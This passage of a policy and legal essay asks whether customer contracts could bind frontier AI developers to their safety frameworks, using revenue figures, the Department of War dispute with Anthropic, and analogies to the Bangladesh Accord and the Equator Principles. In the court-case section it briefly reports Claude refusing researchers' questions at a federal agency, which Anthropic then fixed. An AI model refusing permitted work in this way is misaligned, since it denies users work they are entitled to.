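If the customer instead pays $6 million at the start of each year, the developer has already received $5 million of the $11 million by month 14. Under the standard terms, fees are non-refundable except where the law or the agreement provides otherwise, so even a customer that left for cause would have to claim that $5 million as damages. Under part 6, the developer refunds the $5 million without the customer having to claim it as damages.

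The customer does not profit from leaving, because it still needs a model for the other 22 months. If a replacement costs $550,000 a month, the customer pays $1.1 million more than it had planned, and the $600,000 credit covers just over half of the increase. It also has to pay to move its systems. A customer would use part 6 when it had lost confidence in the developer or had other reasons to leave, and seldom for financial gain.

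### What one contract can deter

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October for a public sale of its shares, and the press reports that followed give its revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts revenue for the nine months to 30 September at $33.2 billion. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives about $16.3 billion for the first half, which leaves roughly $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or $184 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the $600,000 credit in less than five minutes and the $11 million in under an hour and a half.

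One ordinary contract therefore deters almost nothing. A hundred of them would put $600 million a year at risk, a little under 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Putting 10% at risk would take about 1,100 contracts. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026), just over 1,900 customers had spent at least $1 million in the past year, and about 250 of them had spent at least $10 million. More than half of those 1,900 customers would therefore have to hold the clause and spend as much as the customer in the example.

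A few very large buyers could do the same with far less coordination. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months. That averages $1.7 billion each. One customer of that size with the specimen clause would put as much revenue at risk as about 370 customers like the one in the example.

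Credits alone would be a weak deterrent, even if the developer owed them to a hundred customers. If releasing a model six weeks early raised revenue by 1% over those weeks, the developer would gain about $77 million at Anthropic's recent pace and owe $60 million in credits. The risk of losing customers is a stronger deterrent, but rapid growth weakens it. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.3 billion between the second and third quarters, while a hundred customers like the one in the example bring in $150 million a quarter, less than 3% of that increase. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Sacra, an investment research site, notes that Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.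 A company that short of capacity could probably sell a departing customer's share to another.

Slower growth would change this quickly. Observer reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts such fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills.

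Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract. These customers mainly lack information, so the notices and certificates in parts 3 and 4 are more useful to them than anything in part 6.

Publishing a breach could cost the developer more than the credits would. At the top of the price range it set on 10 November, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion. If news of a broken safety promise lowered that by 0.1 per cent, shareholders would lose about $1 billion, or 1,700 credits. Investors might also not react, and nobody can know in advance whether they would.

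### When keeping the promise hurts the customer

A developer that follows its framework may have to withdraw a model its customers use, which would give even a customer that insisted on the framework a reason to want the developer to ignore it.

In the recent cases that Observer and The Indian Express describe, customers went without new models but kept their existing services. On 9 November Anthropic released two variants of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and limited Mythos to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research. A customer that fails the vetting can still buy Fable. Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Withdrawing a model that a bank already uses for fraud checks would be much more disruptive.

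The standard terms deal poorly with a developer withdrawing a model that turns out to be too capable. Anthropic may suspend a service without liability if there is a risk to the service, an unlawful use or a sharp rise in costs. This wording does not clearly cover a model that is too capable, because the risk is to other people. OpenAI may suspend access in a "Security Emergency", but its definition of that term concerns dangerous use by the customer or the customer's users. If OpenAI treated the withdrawal as an update that reduces functionality, the customer could leave but might still owe the $11 million.

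Large customers often negotiate service credits for downtime, which would give the developer a financial reason to keep a model online in breach of its framework. At the highest rate in the template from Bridge and colleagues, half a month's fees, withdrawing a model for a month would cost the developer $250,000 for the customer in the example. Keeping it online in breach would cost $600,000, but only if the customer could prove the breach. If the chance of proof were below about 42%, breaking the promise would be cheaper on credits alone. Part 7 removes this incentive by removing the $250,000 credit.

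As drafted, though, part 7 would let a developer retire an expensive model and call it a safety measure. It would also protect a developer whose own breach made the withdrawal necessary, for instance one that released a model without the required test and discovered the danger afterwards. Two sentences would fix most of this and adapt the compromise on payment from Terms.Law:

> Part 7 applies only if the Developer identifies the listed commitment that required the withdrawal, and does not apply if an earlier breach made the withdrawal necessary. The Customer pays nothing for a withdrawn model and may end this contract without penalty if the Developer does not restore it or supply an equivalent within 45 days.

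The customer in the example would then save $500,000 for each month without the model and could leave after 45 days. It would still bear the cost of the interruption, which for a bank without a second supplier could be far more than the fees. That gives the customer a reason to keep quiet when it suspects that the developer should have withdrawn a model and hasn't. The specimen clause does not oblige customers to enforce it, and those that depend most on a model have the least reason to try.

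## Whether developers would agree, and what happened when other voluntary codes became contract terms

No published contract appears to bind a frontier developer to its safety framework. OpenAI's standard and federal agreements do not include its frameworks, and the closest provisions in Anthropic's school terms are general promises to obey the law and its own corporate rules. Cloud partnerships and investment agreements are mostly confidential, so one of them could contain such a clause without outsiders knowing.

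Some public deals contain terms similar to parts of the specimen clause. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on that claim. Part 5 similarly has a neutral expert decide a question that the developer would otherwise decide alone. The same month, OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware written commitments on safety oversight so that they would not oppose its restructuring, but customers can't enforce those commitments.

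OpenAI has published part of its contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The published part, quoted in Howard and Versweyveld's *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". This wording is too general to incorporate OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and it limits how the department uses the model, not how OpenAI develops it.

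Howard and Versweyveld also dispute OpenAI's claim that the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. One reason for doubt is that the quoted wording stops the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or "Department policy" requires human control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. Current-version incorporation has the same weakness, except that there the developer can change the terms.

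### The fight over Anthropic's terms at the Department of War

The best-documented contract dispute over a developer's safety terms began because the customer wanted them removed. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

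In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

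Anthropic and the department had been arguing over individual words. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), which relies partly on private sources, reports that the department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought that phrase would let the department escape the restriction. Negotiations continued after the department formally declared Anthropic a risk, and the next day the under secretary handling the talks emailed Anthropic that they were "very close".

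Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had misused the procurement statute he relied on. But a customer that dislikes a developer's safety terms can still buy elsewhere, and Lin noted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Anthropic lost a parallel case under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by a two-to-one vote on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require proof of bad intent. The majority found it enough that Claude had refused to answer researchers'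 questions at one agency and that Anthropic had, according to the government's evidence, objected to a possible operation, because the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse to cooperate during fighting.

Lin had taken a milder view of similar evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the refusals. Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to the operation.

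On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

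This dispute is weak evidence that customers don't want safety frameworks in their contracts. The contested terms restricted the department's use of Claude, whereas the specimen clause restricts the developer. A promise to test models for biological risk would not have stopped the department from doing anything lawful. Federal buyers have also shown that they want control over changes, since OpenAI accepted a term in its federal agreement that no material update takes effect until both sides sign.

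The military would be less likely to accept Part 7, which lets a developer withdraw a model without liability when its framework requires this. The department said it feared losing the model in the middle of an operation. Jacobin's *Trump’s Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026) describes a proposed clause for all federal agencies that would require developers to supply their technology "for any lawful government purpose". If the government adopted the clause, a developer whose framework required it to withdraw a dangerous model could have to break either the framework or the contract.

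The dispute also gives some idea of what a developer will risk. The agreement was worth $200 million, about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic knew about the threatened designation when it refused, and it later gave the court unrebutted evidence that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It clearly took those two restrictions seriously, but that doesn't mean it would accept similar costs for restrictions on its own conduct.

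Other developers may conclude that safety terms are a liability when they sell to the government. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made this argument in a brief, saying no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

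### Would developers promise less?

If a hundred banks obtained the specimen clause, the developer's lawyers would read each new sentence of the framework as a possible claim by a hundred customers. They would change "will" to "may" and move detail into documents that the contracts don't mention. Customers could enforce the framework, but it would contain less, and the public would lose information because it reads the same document.

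Under SB 53, large developers can no longer stop publishing their frameworks. But the law only sets the topics, which METR says include work with third parties and the security of model weights, and each developer decides how strict its commitments are. Comparison with competitors puts some pressure on developers, but only if buyers or journalists care about the result. Anyone can compare the frameworks, and Williams and Freund did this kind of close reading when Anthropic changed its policy.

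The record since SB 53 took effect is mixed, with two signs that developers are diluting their commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for the law, which leaves their older policies outside it. OpenAI also plans to clarify the disputed GPT-5.3-Codex safeguard in favor of the narrower reading.

Developers were weakening their frameworks when nobody could sue over them. Anthropic's larger retreat, version 3.0, is harder to blame on legal risk because Karnofsky began pushing for it seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. OpenAI's exception for when competitors are less careful also predates the law.

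*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Thomas Linden, Rishabh Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect. The policies became considerably longer, covered more of what companies did with data and were more specific on average. But many of those that covered more also became vaguer. The GDPR specifies what a privacy policy must contain in much more detail than SB 53 does for safety frameworks, so developers have more room to be vague than websites had.

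The specimen clause limits dilution of a developer's framework only for customers who already have the clause in their contracts, since they could treat vaguer wording as a weakening. A new customer would have to negotiate from the vaguer text.

### A model of pledges between competitors

In a 2021 model by Han and colleagues, developers may decline to promise anything. Two developers race over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The winner takes a prize worth 100 per round on average, or the two share it if they finish together. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

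The prize is so large that the other payments hardly matter. Two careful developers get 50 each per round. Two careless ones finish sooner and get 75 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so they are better off both being careful only if the risk of disaster exceeds a third. But a careless developer racing a careful one wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round before allowing for disaster. A developer that thinks its competitor is equally likely to be careful or careless will therefore be careful only if the risk exceeds about 78%. When the risk is between a third and 78%, each developer has a reason to be careless, even though both would be better off if both were careful.

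Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be careful. A pledge takes effect only if both make it, and if one developer breaks it, its competitor or an outside institution can slow it down. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. At low risk, most refused to pledge and moved fast, which counts as the right outcome in the model. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that pledged, kept their word and punished those that didn't became the most common. At higher risk, developers were careful without a pledge.

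Punishing every careless developer, whether or not it had made a pledge, did worse. Where punishment was easy to impose and effective, it discouraged risks that were worth taking in the model. Where it was hard to impose, many developers in the middle range stayed careless.

This supports letting developers decide what to promise and then holding them to it, but it is only suggestive, because several of the model's assumptions don't fit a customer contract. In the model, a pledge takes effect only if the competitor also pledges, so it resembles Anthropic's promises in Appendix A more than the specimen clause, which binds one developer whatever its competitors do. Punishment in the main simulations cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the credit in part 6 would barely affect a large developer. The model also assumes that cheating is easy to see, when in a laboratory it is very hard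 to see.

The largest gap is that a disaster in the model harms only the careless developer, which loses its winnings. In the paper, a "socially beneficial" outcome is one where the developers' combined payoffs are high.

### Factory safety after Rana Plaza

In the Bangladesh Accord, companies accepted binding safety promises that outsiders could enforce. The Rana Plaza building, which housed clothing factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering over 1,600 factories and about two million workers. The brands promised to require their suppliers to accept independent inspections and repair hazards by set deadlines, to stop buying from those that refused, and to pay prices that made the repairs affordable. The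 unions could take a brand to binding arbitration.

They did so twice, in July and October 2016, claiming that two brands had failed to make suppliers repair factories on time and had not helped make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the tribunal, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, ruled that the claims could proceed. The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018. The first settlement's terms are confidential. In the second, the brand paid $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each. Neither brand has been named publicly.

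By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in its first inspections. Gap had offered to sign the Accord if the others changed its terms on disputes, and Walmart also objected to those terms. They and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no right to take companies to arbitration. The Alliance reported about 93% of repairs complete by the end of 2018, so arbitration can't explain most of the Accord's progress. The Alliance covered fewer factories and each scheme measured its own progress, so the figures don't show which did better. Both schemes inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs.

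The Accord differs from the specimen clause in ways that mostly made it easier to enforce. The unions sued on behalf of the people a breach would harm. Inspectors could check a fire door or a cracked column against a building standard, but most AI safeguards have no comparable standard. The brands were also the buyers, and they promised to use their purchasing power over many small suppliers. An AI customer wants a promise from one of a few large suppliers that it can't easily replace.

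The timing is also discouraging, because brands accepted arbitration only after a disaster killed more than 1,100 people, and two of the largest American retailers refused even then. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to the White House commitment, which has no enforcement procedure.

### Wal-Mart's supplier code

A contract can include a safety code without benefiting the people the code is meant to protect. Since 1992, Wal-Mart had put a code of conduct into its contracts with foreign suppliers. The code required suppliers to follow local law and industry standards on pay, hours and working conditions, and it let Wal-Mart inspect factories and cancel orders. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California, alleging that their employers routinely broke the code. They said only 8% of Wal-Mart's audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that managers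 coached workers on what to tell the auditors.

In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case brought by workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers. The court held that the contracts allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the suppliers, but that Wal-Mart had not promised them it would do any monitoring, so the workers had no promise to enforce as beneficiaries. The court also rejected the workers' arguments that Wal-Mart was their employer, had been negligent and had unjustly profited.

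A bank that holds the specimen clause is in Wal-Mart's position because it can demand the certificate and the expert's decision but hasn't promised anyone that it will. If the bank ignored an obvious breach, people harmed by the developer's model would struggle to sue the bank under the contract. That makes the clause safer for customers to sign but less useful to the public. The comparison is imperfect because Wal-Mart imposed its own code on suppliers that depended on its orders, whereas a developer writes its framework itself.

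### Loans under the Equator Principles

Banks are among the customers most likely to understand the specimen clause, because many already write a voluntary code into their own contracts. Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 to manage the environmental and social risks of large projects such as dams and pipelines, and more than 120 institutions have since adopted them. The principles apply to project finance when a project costs $10 million or more. For projects with significant risks, the borrower promises in the loan agreement to obey local environmental and social laws, follow a management plan written for that project, and report at least once a year. If the borrower falls short, the bank works with it on a remedy, and may use its rights under the loan if the borrower still hasn't complied after a grace period.

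The borrower promises to carry out a specific plan that turns general principles into tasks for one site. Schedule B likewise turns a safety framework into specific tasks. The remedies also follow a similar order, with reports first and the threat of withdrawal later.

Evidence on the code's effects mostly concerns the banks. In *Banking on the Equator*, Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam (2007) found that banks that adopted it had significantly different social, ethical and environmental policies from those of other banks. They also found that shareholders did not react badly when a bank signed, and concluded that banks used the code to signal responsible conduct. However, banks with stronger policies may have been more willing to sign, and the study did not measure whether rivers or villages near the projects fared better. Loan agreements are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether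 a bank enforced one.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline exposed a gap in the code. Seventeen banks, most of them signatories, lent $2.5 billion for the project, which the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe opposed. In wealthy countries the code largely required only compliance with national law, so banks could finance the pipeline without applying the code's stricter international standards on Indigenous peoples. In 2017 ten banks asked for the code to be strengthened, and a new version followed in 2020. Lenders can use a covenant to enforce only what the code contains, and customers could likewise enforce only what a developer's safety framework contains.

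Borrowers accept these terms because they need the money and many lenders ask for much the same. A bank buying access to an AI model can't rely on either pressure. The bank also has less at stake financially, because a lender may lose its loan if a project fails, while the bank may lose nothing if a developer skips a test.

### Which customers could obtain which terms

Developers would probably agree to give notice of changes before they agreed to anything else. They already publish each new version of their frameworks, so giving notice on the day of publication would take almost no extra effort. Sixty days' advance notice is a bigger concession because the old commitment stays in force in the meantime.

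A right to leave the contract is a larger request, but it has a precedent in OpenAI's Security Measures. What the right costs the developer depends on how much committed spending it would have to release, so a customer could ask for the right at renewal or limit it to the last year of a long contract.

Developers would agree to credits and a certificate of compliance last. The money is trivial to them, but shareholders of a company that had just gone public could use against it a finding that it had broken its framework. The table gives a rough judgement of what different customers could expect.

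| Customer | Notice | Right to leave | Credit for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small business on standard terms | On publication, if the developer offers it to everyone | Already has it if it has no minimum spend | No |
| Bank spending $2 million a year under a long contract | Probably, though perhaps 30 days instead of 60 | Possible, most likely at renewal | Unlikely |
| One of a developer's few largest customers | Yes, with reasons | Probably | Possible if small and capped |
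| Customer of a cloud provider | Of published changes | Easy if its minimum spend covers several developers' models | No |
| Federal agency | Probably, given the signature rule OpenAI accepted | Usually already has it | Unlikely, and a military buyer may reject part 7 |

The largest customers have the most leverage to get a written clause, but they often need it least because they can call the developer's chief executive. A mid-sized bank needs the clause more but is less likely to get it, especially while developers are short of computing capacity.

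Joint requests would change that balance, as they did for the Equator banks. Ten banks could send a developer the same sentence before their next renewals:

> The Developer will send the Customer the text of any change to its safety framework, with reasons, at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The Customer may end this contract without penalty within 60 days of receiving the text.

The sentence requires no expert, certificate or proof of breach. Because it applies to any change, the parties need not argue about whether a revision weakens the framework. A developer would object that a bank could leave over a corrected typing error, and the banks could then offer to limit the right to changes in the commitments listed in a short Schedule B.
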